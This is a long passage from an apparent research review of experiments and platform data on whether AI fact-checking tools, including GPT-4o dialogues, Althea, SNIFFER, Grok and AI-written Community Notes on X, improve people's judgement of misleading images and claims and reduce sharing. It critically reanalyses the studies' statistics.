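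transfer effect = E[*Y*(*c*) − *Y*(*k*)]

Here *Y*(*c*) is a person's later unaided accuracy on new claims after practising with the AI, *Y*(*k*) is the same person's accuracy after some other activity, and E is the average over people and claims. Suppose people who have practised with an AI judge 85% of claims correctly with it and 60% without it, so the tool-removal cost is 25 points. If people who spent the same time reading unrelated news also score 60%, the transfer effect is zero, which means that practising with the AI made unaided accuracy neither better nor worse than reading the news did.

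### Two studies of headlines with pictures

In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 80 people judge whether headline-image pairs were real or fake. The researchers picked eight pairs that were hard to judge by plausibility alone, because some were true but looked unlikely, such as a real picture of Donald Trump at McDonald's, and others were fabricated but looked credible. Each person rated four pairs, discussed each one with GPT-4o for three rounds, and rated it again. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90%. When people then judged four new pairs without the AI, their accuracy was about 60%, not significantly different from the starting level (p = 0.88).

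People therefore learned the answers but showed no sign of learning how to check claims. The test came right after a short session, though, and more practice might have had more effect.

The same group then ran a longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 105 people for sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4, and analysed the 67 who completed all three and passed the attention checks. The fake items combined AI-generated pictures with invented captions, so the study did not cover out-of-context images. In each session, participants rated four items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds, rated them again, and then rated new items without help.

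Accuracy on the discussed items was 21.3 percentage points higher after the conversation, averaged over the three sessions. On the new items that followed, which participants judged without the AI, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy on fake items fell by 12.9 points every two weeks, or about 26 points over the whole study, while accuracy on real items hardly changed.

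Accuracy fell less on a second unaided measure, the ratings people made at the start of each session before any contact with the AI. It dropped by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, which wasn't statistically significant (the plausible range runs from a drop of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7). These ratings are also the better guide to lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since people last used the AI. The other test came at the end of a 40-minute session, when people may have been tired or still inclined to wait for the answer.

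Rani and colleagues interpret the 8.5-point gap between the two declines as a sign of short-term dependency or fatigue, with some recovery between sessions. A rough calculation from their published statistics, treating the declines as independent, gives the gap a margin of error of about 12 points, so the declines may not really differ.

The study also can't show what happens when people rely on an AI that is wrong, because the researchers ran their system on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it misclassified. In the conversations, people who started with the wrong answer changed it 81% of the time. In everyday use, the same willingness to change their answers would also lead them to accept the AI's errors, as people did with the wrong explanations in the previous section.

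The AI also offered little that people could learn from. It was instructed to persuade them of the right answer and told that they could not look anything up or read its sources. One fake item had a caption about the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The participant suspected from the start that it was fake, and GPT-4o replied with information about the Forum's aims, founder and achievements, without discussing the picture. The participant became more confident that the item was fake, but the conversation contained nothing about how to recognise an AI-generated image.

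### What a comparison group would show

Everyone in the four-week study used the AI, so the study can't show that the AI caused the 15-point decline. People may have put in less effort by the third session. The items in week 4 may also have been harder, and the analysis adjusts for differences between participants but not between items. If a group without AI had judged the same items in the same weeks and fallen by 10 points, the AI would account for about 5 of the 15 points. If that group had improved by 5 points through practice, the AI would account for a loss of about 20 points.

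Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such group. They say one would help distinguish a loss of skill from reliance on the AI, but it is first needed to establish that the AI contributed to the decline at all. Trattner makes the same objection.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that unassisted performance fell by 15 percentage points "compared to before the study started". The paper measures that drop from the test just after the first AI session. Accuracy before the first conversation, the measure closest to the article's wording, fell by a non-significant 6.8 points, which the article doesn't mention. The article also says that people were "21 percent more accurate" with the AI, but the paper's figure is in percentage points. A 21-point rise from 60% to 81%, for example, is a relative increase of 35%.

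MIT News also reports that a fifth of participants became "Dependency Developers", who gradually came to accept the AI's guidance passively. The researchers based this label on their reading of participants' written comments, and the categories are loose. The paper quotes the same remark from one participant, P48, about having been "fairly passive" as an example of both a dependency developer and a "growing skeptic".

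A larger experiment included the missing comparison, though it used text claims. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) recruited 961 people in the United States and tested them again after about ten days. One group received a verdict and its supporting evidence from Althea, a fact-checking system built on the open model gpt-oss-120b. A second group used Althea to explore the evidence step by step. A third read unrelated news, and a fourth checked the claims with whatever websites and tools they normally used.

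| Group | First session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Own search | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |

On new claims, people who had used the AI did about as well as people who had read unrelated news. The published test statistics imply a margin of error of about 8 points on each difference between the groups. One session with the AI therefore did not measurably improve people's skill, and it is unlikely to have caused a loss as large as 15 points. Three sessions over a month could still have a different effect.

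In the group that read unrelated news, accuracy on the repeated claims fell by about 9 points in ten days, although nobody in the group had used the AI. Seeing a claim before can make it feel truer, which may explain part of this fall. The four-week study avoided that problem by using new items, but it still needed a comparison because unaided accuracy can drop for reasons unrelated to AI.

The 77.1% for people who did their own searching is the most striking figure in the table, but also the least reliable. Churina and colleagues recruited this group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Only 46% returned for the second session, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and those who returned may have been more capable or motivated than those who did not. The researchers report that the group stays ahead even under a worst-case adjustment for dropout.

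Those who returned had scored about 76% in the first session, when they could search, and they scored 77% on new claims when they were supposed to have no tools. A single session of searching would have to teach people a lot for them to do as well without searching. It seems at least as likely that these participants were better at the task from the start, or that some of them searched again.

### SNIFFER and the chatbot based on it

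The experiment most relevant to the flood photograph is by Jaidka and colleagues, who used genuine pictures with false captions. One picture showed a 2020 parade in Ohio where Amish people showed support for Donald Trump. The false caption said that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024.

The researchers based their chatbot on SNIFFER, the detector of mismatched captions from the previous section. Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) built SNIFFER from an open vision-language model. SNIFFER's internal check compares the caption with what the picture shows, using a Google tool to identify people and things in the picture. The external check runs a reverse image search and compares the caption with the text of the pages it finds. The language model then uses both results to write a verdict with an explanation.

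In one of the paper's examples, the caption names three British politicians, but the internal check identified the man in the picture as Tim Henman, a former tennis player. The external check found pages about the funeral of another player, Elena Baltacha. For the flood post, the internal check would find nothing wrong, because a bus in brown water fits the words "Market Street this morning". Only the external check could find the newspaper's archive page and its date.

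SNIFFER labelled 88.4% of pairs correctly on NewsCLIPpings, a benchmark that creates false pairs by swapping pictures between news stories. The internal check alone reached 88.2%, without any retrieved pages. A swapped picture often shows the wrong person, which a model can detect. An old photograph of the right subject has much less visible mismatch to detect, so the benchmark score is weak evidence of how SNIFFER would perform on posts like the one about the flood.

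In a small test of SNIFFER, Qi and colleagues had ten people judge 20 news items before and after reading its explanations. People recognised 69% of the items as fake without help. After reading the explanations, they corrected 87% of their wrong judgements, or about 54 of 62. But all 20 items were fake, so somebody who became suspicious of everything would have scored perfectly. The test also had no later session, so it can't show whether people learned anything.

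Jaidka and colleagues' chatbot followed a script modelled on SNIFFER's two checks, rather than running SNIFFER itself. Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model from 2024, wrote the replies. SNIFFER's 88.4% therefore can't be assumed for the chatbot. In five steps, the chatbot prompted the participant to describe the picture, compare it with the claim, consider the original caption and source, and weigh the evidence. It then summed up.

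### Immediate effects in three countries

Jaidka and colleagues collected their first round of data in the United States, India and Singapore between October 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned people to the chatbot, a written explanation, links to sources alone, or unrelated news as a control. The paper reports about 2,200 people in its main analysis, which matches the chatbot and control groups combined. The published counts for all four groups add up to about 4,280.

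The chatbot improved discernment immediately, but only slightly. On the 1-to-5 scale described in the first section, the chatbot group averaged 3.27 and the control group 3.21. The standardised difference, *d*, was 0.097 (p = .023), or about a tenth of the typical spread between individuals. A randomly chosen person from the chatbot group would score higher than one from the control group about 53% of the time. Links and written explanations produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant.

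All three kinds of help made people less willing to share the false claims, with *d* between −0.11 and −0.12. Average willingness was 2.54 out of 5 in both the chatbot and links groups, compared with 2.70 in the control group. Links hadn't measurably improved discernment, but they may have made people more careful about sharing. The researchers measured sharing only for false claims, so the result could partly reflect a general reluctance to share anything.

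The reductions were clearest in India and Singapore. None was significant in the United States, where the researchers collected data in the weeks before the presidential election. But the American estimate for the chatbot (*d* = −0.107) was close to the overall estimate, so it may have fallen short of significance only because the national sample was smaller.

### One week later

About a week later, the researchers retested roughly half of the participants. They calculated how much each group's discernment had changed since the first session and subtracted the control group's change. The result for the chatbot group was −0.100 points (p = .090). The paper presents this as evidence that the chatbot's benefit did not last and may have reversed.

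The chatbot group could drop relative to the control group without ending up below it, because it started the week ahead, by 0.073 points according to the analysis of individual items. Losing that lead would by itself produce a relative change of −0.073. Adding the initial gain to the later change gives a rough estimate of how the groups compared at the end.

| Group | Initial gain over control | Change over the week, relative to control | Implied difference after a week |
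|---|---|---|---|
| Links | +0.004 | +0.017 | +0.021 |
| Written explanation | +0.017 | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Chatbot | +0.073 | −0.100 | −0.027 |

The last column is approximate because the two sessions used partly different items and not everyone returned. Each change over the week has a standard error of almost 0.06, so all three final differences could easily be due to chance. Almost three quarters of the chatbot's decline could be the initial gain wearing off.

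Jaidka and colleagues also observe that the decline was largest for the chatbot and smallest for the links, and attribute this to how interactive and detailed each kind of help was. A simpler explanation, based on the table, is that the groups that gained most at first had the most to lose.

Some results from individual countries are stronger. In India, the researchers also measured the change from the last false item each person rated in the first session. On this measure, the chatbot group fell by 0.53 points more than the control group (p < .001). The groups with links and written explanations fell by about 0.25 points, though not significantly, so part of the decline may again be a fading gain. More worryingly, the chatbot group in India declined by a similar amount on claims the chatbot had never discussed. Forgotten corrections can't easily explain that decline, which is the closest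 evidence in this experiment of a loss of skill.

In Singapore, the chatbot group did worse than before on claims it had already seen (*d* = −0.448, p = .015), but this comparison involved only 113 people. On new claims, it did slightly better, if anything. The American data showed no consistent effect. With three countries and several ways of measuring change, a few strong results could appear by chance, and a formal test found no sign that the effect differed between countries (p = .77). The pooled estimate is therefore the better guide, and it is consistent with either no lasting effect or some harm.

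Trattner points out that tests with and without web search measure different abilities. Someone who had learned to look for an earlier copy of a picture could not use that skill in a test without search. To find out whether people had learned to check the flood photograph, a follow-up would have to let them search and record whether they searched.

### Answering or questioning

An AI can tell people the answer or ask questions that lead them to it. MIT News presents questioning as the remedy for dependence on AI, and quotes Valdemar Danry, one of the lead researchers, as saying that an AI that "asks" is better at getting people to learn.

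The four-week study provides only weak evidence for this. The researchers used a language model to classify the AI's conversational moves, then correlated each move with people's accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions, such as asking which details the person could verify, were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (r = −0.18) and higher accuracy afterwards (r = 0.29, p = .047). The second correlation is barely significant, and the researchers tested up to 21 moves at three stages. Guiding questions were absent in only 8 of the 48 cases, so the correlation depends heavily on those few.

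People's accuracy could also have affected how many guiding questions they were asked. Guiding questions had their strongest correlation, 0.46, with accuracy before each session's conversation. People may have learned from the questions in earlier sessions, but GPT-4o adapted its replies to each person and may simply have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. "Deep probing", the other method the press account recommends, had a correlation of only 0.19 with later accuracy, which wasn't significant. The paper defines it as asking follow-up questions about a person's answers, whereas the press account describes it as gently persuasive statements.

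Experiments that randomly assigned people to a style of help are more informative, and they don't favour questioning. Jaidka and colleagues' chatbot, which asked a question at every step, had no measurable benefit after a week. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, people who explored the evidence with Althea's guidance scored 58.7% on new claims, compared with 60.8% for people who were given a verdict. The guided group kept up more of its checking habits, such as comparing sources, but was no more accurate.

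One reason may be that people could answer the chatbot's questions without checking the claim themselves. In a sample conversation about the Amish parade, the chatbot asked whether the claim mentioned the same state and year as the original caption. The participant answered that many Amish people live in Ohio, which made the march "more truthful". Although the participant had answered every question, the chatbot made the decisive comparison by pointing out that the claim was about Pennsylvania in 2024 and the photograph was from Ohio in 2020. A better model would probably have noticed the misunderstanding and asked again, but it could just as easily have supplied the answer more smoothly.

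Evidence from other subjects is more favourable to guided help, at least when people are trying to learn. Trattner cites an experiment in high-school mathematics that compared students given unrestricted AI with students who never had it. Those with AI did better during practice but worse in a later test. A version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. That experiment had a comparison group, unlike the colonoscopy study that MIT News cites as proof that doctors who used AI got worse at detecting cancer. Those doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards, but other things may have changed over the same period.

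Fact-checking chatbots don't yet withdraw help gradually, as teachers do. Jaidka and colleagues propose a dialogue in which the chatbot demonstrates the whole check once, then leaves out more steps with each new claim over several days. For the flood photograph, the chatbot would run the reverse image search and point to "November 2019" on the archive page. For the next suspicious picture, it would ask the person to run the search and find the date.

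## Does automated fact-checking reduce belief in false claims and their spread?

A person who judges claims well in an experiment may still share a false post. Platforms want to know whether automated fact-checking reduces the number of people who believe, see and share such posts. Studies measure different outcomes among these, so a large effect in one study may be compatible with almost no effect in another.

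### Belief, willingness to share, actual sharing and reach

Suppose a correction tells readers that the photograph of the flooded bus dates from November 2019. One reader may stop believing the post but share it anyway because the picture is striking. Another may say in a survey that they wouldn't share it, then share it when a friend posts it. If a thousand people reposted it before the correction appeared, the correction may hardly change the post's reach (the number of times people saw it).

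Survey experiments can measure belief and stated willingness to share. Researchers randomly assign participants to see a correction or not, so they can show that the correction caused a change, but participants can't repost anything. Earlier research found that stated willingness correlates with real sharing, but a ten-point fall in stated willingness doesn't necessarily mean a ten-point fall in real sharing.

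Platform records count real reposts and views but don't measure belief. A user may stop reposting a corrected post because supporting it in public has become embarrassing, even if they still believe it.

### GPT-3.5 and 40 political headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, each with its picture. Half of the headlines were true. Half favoured Democrats and the other half favoured Republicans. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it.

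The researchers gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, the text of each headline without its picture and asked whether the headline was likely to be true. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false (90%) and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, calling only three true (15%) and four false (20%), and was unsure about the other 13 (65%).

One group always saw ChatGPT's answers, a second could open them with a click, and a third saw checks written by people. A control group saw only the headlines. Discernment here is the percentage of true headlines that people believed, or would share, minus the percentage of false ones. The table shows each group's difference from the control group in percentage points.

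| What people saw | Discernment in belief | Discernment in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers, always shown | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT's answers, on request | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Human fact-checks | +18.1 | +9.0 |

On average, only the human checks made a statistically significant difference, but some of ChatGPT's answers did harm. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled true headlines false, belief in them fell by 12.75 points. When it gave uncertain answers about false headlines, belief in them rose by 9.12 points and willingness to share them by 9.77. However, people became 11.09 points more willing to share the true headlines that it confirmed.

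These effects rest on four, two and three headlines respectively, so one unusual headline could have changed them considerably. But the first two account for 3.5 of the 4.5 points by which belief discernment fell. The four true headlines are a fifth of all the true ones, so the effect on them lowered average belief in true headlines by 12.75/5, or 2.6 points. The two false headlines are a tenth of all the false ones, and the effect on them raised average belief in false headlines by 0.9 points.

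### Human checks were also more accurate

The 18-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of human authorship, because the human and ChatGPT checks differed in other ways. The human checks were always right, and ChatGPT's often weren't. Each human check also opened with a plain statement that the claim was true or false, followed by an assessment of whether the publisher was trustworthy. DeVerna and colleagues told participants when a check came from ChatGPT, but didn't tell the other group that people had written theirs. They also collected the human-check data a year later, in 2024, because the paper's reviewers asked for the comparison.

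The difference in accuracy matters most for true headlines. Human checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points, which is most of the 18-point gain, and hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it could do little to raise belief in them. To measure the effect of authorship, an experiment would have to show people the same text attributed to different authors.

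When ChatGPT correctly labeled a headline false, people who chose to open its answer believed the headline 29 points more often than people who left the answer closed. The answers may not have caused this difference, because people weren't assigned at random to open them. Those who did may have already found the headline believable and wanted confirmation.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. People in this group opened the answers for 54% of the headlines. If reading the answers had caused all the differences between those who looked and those who didn't, the group's overall discernment would have been about 15 points below the control group's, but it was only 0.3 points below. Offering the answers on request therefore made little difference to discernment.

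### Newer models

GPT-3.5 answered without searching the web, and its training data didn't cover some of the events in the headlines. A late-2026 model with a search tool would leave far fewer true headlines unresolved. Experiments with newer systems have mostly found benefits. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, for example, people judged claims far more accurately when they saw Althea's verdicts and evidence.

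In a survey experiment reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok or Perplexity, chatbots that people use on X. The checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

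There is less evidence on sharing than on belief. In Jaidka and colleagues' three-country experiment, the chatbot, links and written explanations all slightly reduced people's stated willingness to share false claims. A post on the LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment that used fictional social media posts and randomly varied the kind of fact-check people saw. According to the blog post's title, AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement.

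DeVerna and colleagues' finding that automated fact-checking had no benefit probably doesn't apply to current models. But wrong verdicts probably still mislead people, as they did in that study. Crowd workers in later experiments also followed wrong explanations, though more accurate models make such cases rarer.

### Asking Grok in public

Users of X can tag Grok in a reply to ask whether a post is true and get an answer in the same thread. *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a paper in which Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English-language requests, made from February to September 2025, for Grok or Perplexity to check a post. An earlier version of that paper gives 1,671,841, and Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reported almost 1.4 million. All three figures describe the same project. Fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

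The accuracy figures also changed between versions. In the earlier one, the Grok bot agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of 100 posts, significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other (64.0%). In the later one, with 188 posts and three hired professionals, Grok-3 agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The larger sample or the model may explain the change. In the earlier version, Grok models accessed directly by software agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did.

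The comparison suggests that Grok-3, at 57.9%, came about as close to a professional's verdict as a second professional would. Grok was not necessarily wrong about the other 42.1%, because no system can agree with two professionals who disagree about a post. The comparison doesn't show whether Grok's disagreements were reasonable differences over a vague claim or plain errors. Grok and Perplexity reached opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated, and where such a post was clearly true or false, at least one of them must have been wrong.

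Most of Grok's answers to users on X reach few people. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, just after X introduced the feature. The median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts. An answer may well change the mind of the person who asked, but most people who see the original post will never see the answer.

Grok's speed is also of limited use because people who wanted to verify a post didn't ask until about six hours after it had appeared. Grok then took a median of 2.7 minutes to reply. Its replies still came well before Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. Among posts that people had asked Grok about, the first note that raters found helpful took a median of 21 hours.

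Few posts receive both a note on X and an answer from Grok. Bobek and colleagues found that only 4.9% of the posts in their sample had any note, although many of the questions were jokes or general queries. Wack and Warren looked only at requests for verification, from January and February 2026. X displayed a note on 3.3% of the 29,294 posts in their main sample, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note.

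Grok can also publicly confirm that a post is true, whereas X doesn't display Community Notes that do so. Of the posts it labelled true or false, Grok labelled 51.4% true. Contributors had written 2,981 confirming notes on posts in the study, but only other contributors could see them. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, most of the benefit of human fact-checks came from confirming true headlines.

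### Errors on war footage

Images are a weak point for automated fact-checking. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, X users asked Grok about posts while AI-generated scenes of strikes and recycled war footage were spreading widely. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (DFRLab, 2025) examined Grok's answers, and Chopra (2025) reported in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* that some were inaccurate or contradicted each other. Two people who asked about the same video could therefore form opposite beliefs.

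Only 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's data concerned whether a picture or video was authentic. This probably understates how often pictures mattered, since a question about a genuine photograph with a false date could count as a dispute about the facts. Grok named or linked to a source in 30.4% of its answers and referred vaguely to reports or searches in another 59.8%. Someone asking about the flood photograph would need the link to the archive page but often would not get it.

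### How an AI-written Community Note reaches readers

A Community Note appears directly under a post, so it can reach people who never thought to ask for a fact-check. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes. People and AI both write notes, but only people rate them, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed.

X doesn't simply count the ratings. Its algorithm models each one roughly as

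rating ≈ μ + *b*ᵤ + *b*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating, *b*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *b*ₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, by the note's slant, *f*ₙ. In practice the viewpoint closely follows political leaning. If only people on one side like a note, the last term accounts for their ratings and *b*ₙ stays low. *b*ₙ rises when both sides like the note, and X displays the note once *b*ₙ passes a threshold.

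*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI writer qualifies to take part in Community Notes on X. X reviews the writer's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have links that open, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. A small model then predicts from the wording whether raters would find the notes helpful and free of opinion. None of these tests checks whether the linked page supports the note.

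After that, a writer's daily limit depends on its record:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided has a hit rate of (15 − 5)/100, or 10%, and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit rises to 500. X leaves undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings out of this calculation, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing obscure posts.

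The most productive AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to the company that runs X. It takes posts that users have flagged, including those where people asked Grok "is this true?", and a model predicts which are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and draft up to three notes each. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. The system deletes a note if its early ratings are poor.

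One of these filters addresses the problem with the flood photograph by comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages the note cites. If the note claims a picture is out of context, a cited page must show exactly the same picture. A note that linked to the newspaper's archive could therefore pass, but not one that linked only to the weather bulletin.

### How raters respond

In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings, partly because it deleted weak notes early. Miller and colleagues work on the system they evaluate, but independent studies also find that raters tend to judge AI notes favorably. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the think tank R Street, found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes from September 2025 to March 2026.

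But AI writers may have chosen easier posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, addressed this by comparing notes on the same posts. Their system used Grok to search and GPT-5-mini to write 1,614 notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically moderate raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. The advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme, especially on the right.

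X nevertheless displayed fewer of Li and Bakker's AI notes (13%) than of the human notes they studied (18%). The human notes had usually come first and collected more ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness. When the same person's ratings of an AI note and a human note were compared directly, 71% of comparisons were ties and the AI note won 54% of the rest, a real but modest advantage.

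Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language, but were also more likely to consider them unnecessary, often because the system had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The system had no reverse image search or watermark detector, and Li and Bakker suggest adding both.

Letting people revise AI-drafted notes has worked poorly so far. X introduced these collaborative notes in February 2026. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the revisions made the notes more helpful, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. One likely reason is that too few people rated them. The median collaborative note had five raters, and most people who rated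 the first version didn't return to rate the second.

All these figures measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was true or whether it stopped anyone from sharing the post.

### Displayed notes and reposting

The best evidence on sharing predates AI-written notes. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 had a note displayed. They compared each of these with a group of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted so that together their reposts, likes, replies and views followed the same course as the noted post's until its note appeared. They then estimated the note's effect from the difference that emerged afterward.

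| Outcome | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) used a different method and a much larger set of posts in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, and found that notes reduced later reposting by 61.2%. X's own randomised test had found that users were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a post when they saw its note. The evidence that notes reduce sharing is therefore strong.

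It is the second column of the table that shows how much they reduce it in total. The two columns are linked by a simple product:

total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction after the note

For the average post, about 25% of reposts (11.6/46.1) were still to come when the note appeared, so even a note that stopped every later repost could have prevented only that quarter. Slaughter and colleagues also divided the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The middle column below is calculated from the other two figures in each row.

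| Time from post to note | Reposts still to come | Reduction after the note | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 50% | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 28% | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 11% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 2% | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get quick notes may differ from the others in other ways too, so the rows don't prove how a faster note would have affected a given post. But the arithmetic holds for any correction. In the slowest group, views grew 13.6% more after the note than they otherwise would have, perhaps because the note drew attention to posts people had stopped viewing.

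Notes seem to work at least as well on images as on text. They reduced later reposting by 50.7% for posts with a single image, compared with 37.9% for posts with only text. The effect was also among the largest when the note's writer had raised a concern about altered media.

### What AI authorship might add

These studies estimate the effect of displaying a note, regardless of who wrote it, so they can't show that an AI-written note reduces reposting as much as a human-written one on the same post. De and colleagues leave effects on engagement to future work, Li and Bakker measured ratings, and Miller and colleagues measured ratings, speed and how often people saw the notes.

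One might expect AI notes to have a similar effect, because they must pass the same vote as human notes, and the label that marks them as AI-written appears on the rating form and the note's detail page. But Slaughter and colleagues found larger reductions with simply written notes, and Li and Bakker's AI notes were harder to read than human ones, at about a tenth-grade level compared with seventh-grade. Simple wording may not have caused the larger reductions, but a developer could easily test shorter sentences.

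The stronger case for AI is speed. X sorts flagged posts into feeds, and AI writers with a good record get access to larger feeds, which require less evidence of public doubt. In June 2026, posts were typically ten hours old in the smallest feed and about three hours old in the largest. In R Street's data, raters took a median of about six hours to decide on a note, whether a person or an AI had written it. Adding these medians gives roughly 16 hours for the smallest feed and 9 for the largest. If the pattern from 2023 still held, that difference would move a note from the second row of the table to the first and raise the total reduction in reposts from about 12% to 25%.

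Writing notes faster can't shorten the six hours that raters need. AI writers can only save raters' time, for example by submitting fewer notes that nobody wants. R Street counted 304 ratings per displayed AI note and 908 per displayed human note.

### More corrections and more errors

AI writers also cover more posts. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Other changes at X may have contributed, but 42% of the posts with a helpful note in June had notes only from AI. Human writers proposed about as many notes per month through March 2026 as before, so AI doesn't seem to have driven them away by then.

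When Wack and Warren collected their data, posts with displayed notes still accounted for only 5.3% of the likes on posts that people had asked Grok to verify. If all these notes were on false posts, false posts attracted half of the likes, and reposts were proportional to likes, the notes would cover about 11% of the sharing of false posts. If notes cut the sharing of the posts they were on by 11.6%, as in 2023, total sharing of false posts would fall by a little over 1%. Doubling both the coverage and the effect would increase that reduction to about 5%.

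More notes also mean more errors. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, written before AI writers joined, in which 97% were entirely accurate. If that rate held while displayed notes rose from 100 to 186 a day, notes with errors would rise from 3 a day to between 5 and 6. Most people would accept that for 83 additional accurate notes. But the rate may change, because the Community Writer learns from what raters found helpful. Raters who don't open the links can't tell a correct date from a wrong one, so a confidently worded note with the wrong year might score well.

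This is more serious because a few AI accounts write many of the notes. Soon after the launch, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. By May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, Indicator reported. Thousands of volunteers make different mistakes, whereas a system that misreads one kind of picture may misread it in every post. In R Street's data, AI writers said a post contained manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, three times as often as human writers, so a weakness in judging pictures would affect many of their notes.

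AI writers also depend on people for their evidence, often citing Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and AFP Fact Check. Human contributors rely on such work too, especially for complicated subjects. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that notes on posts linked to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers. If a local newspaper closes and its archive goes offline, an AI writer can no longer link to the paper's dated copy of a flood photograph.
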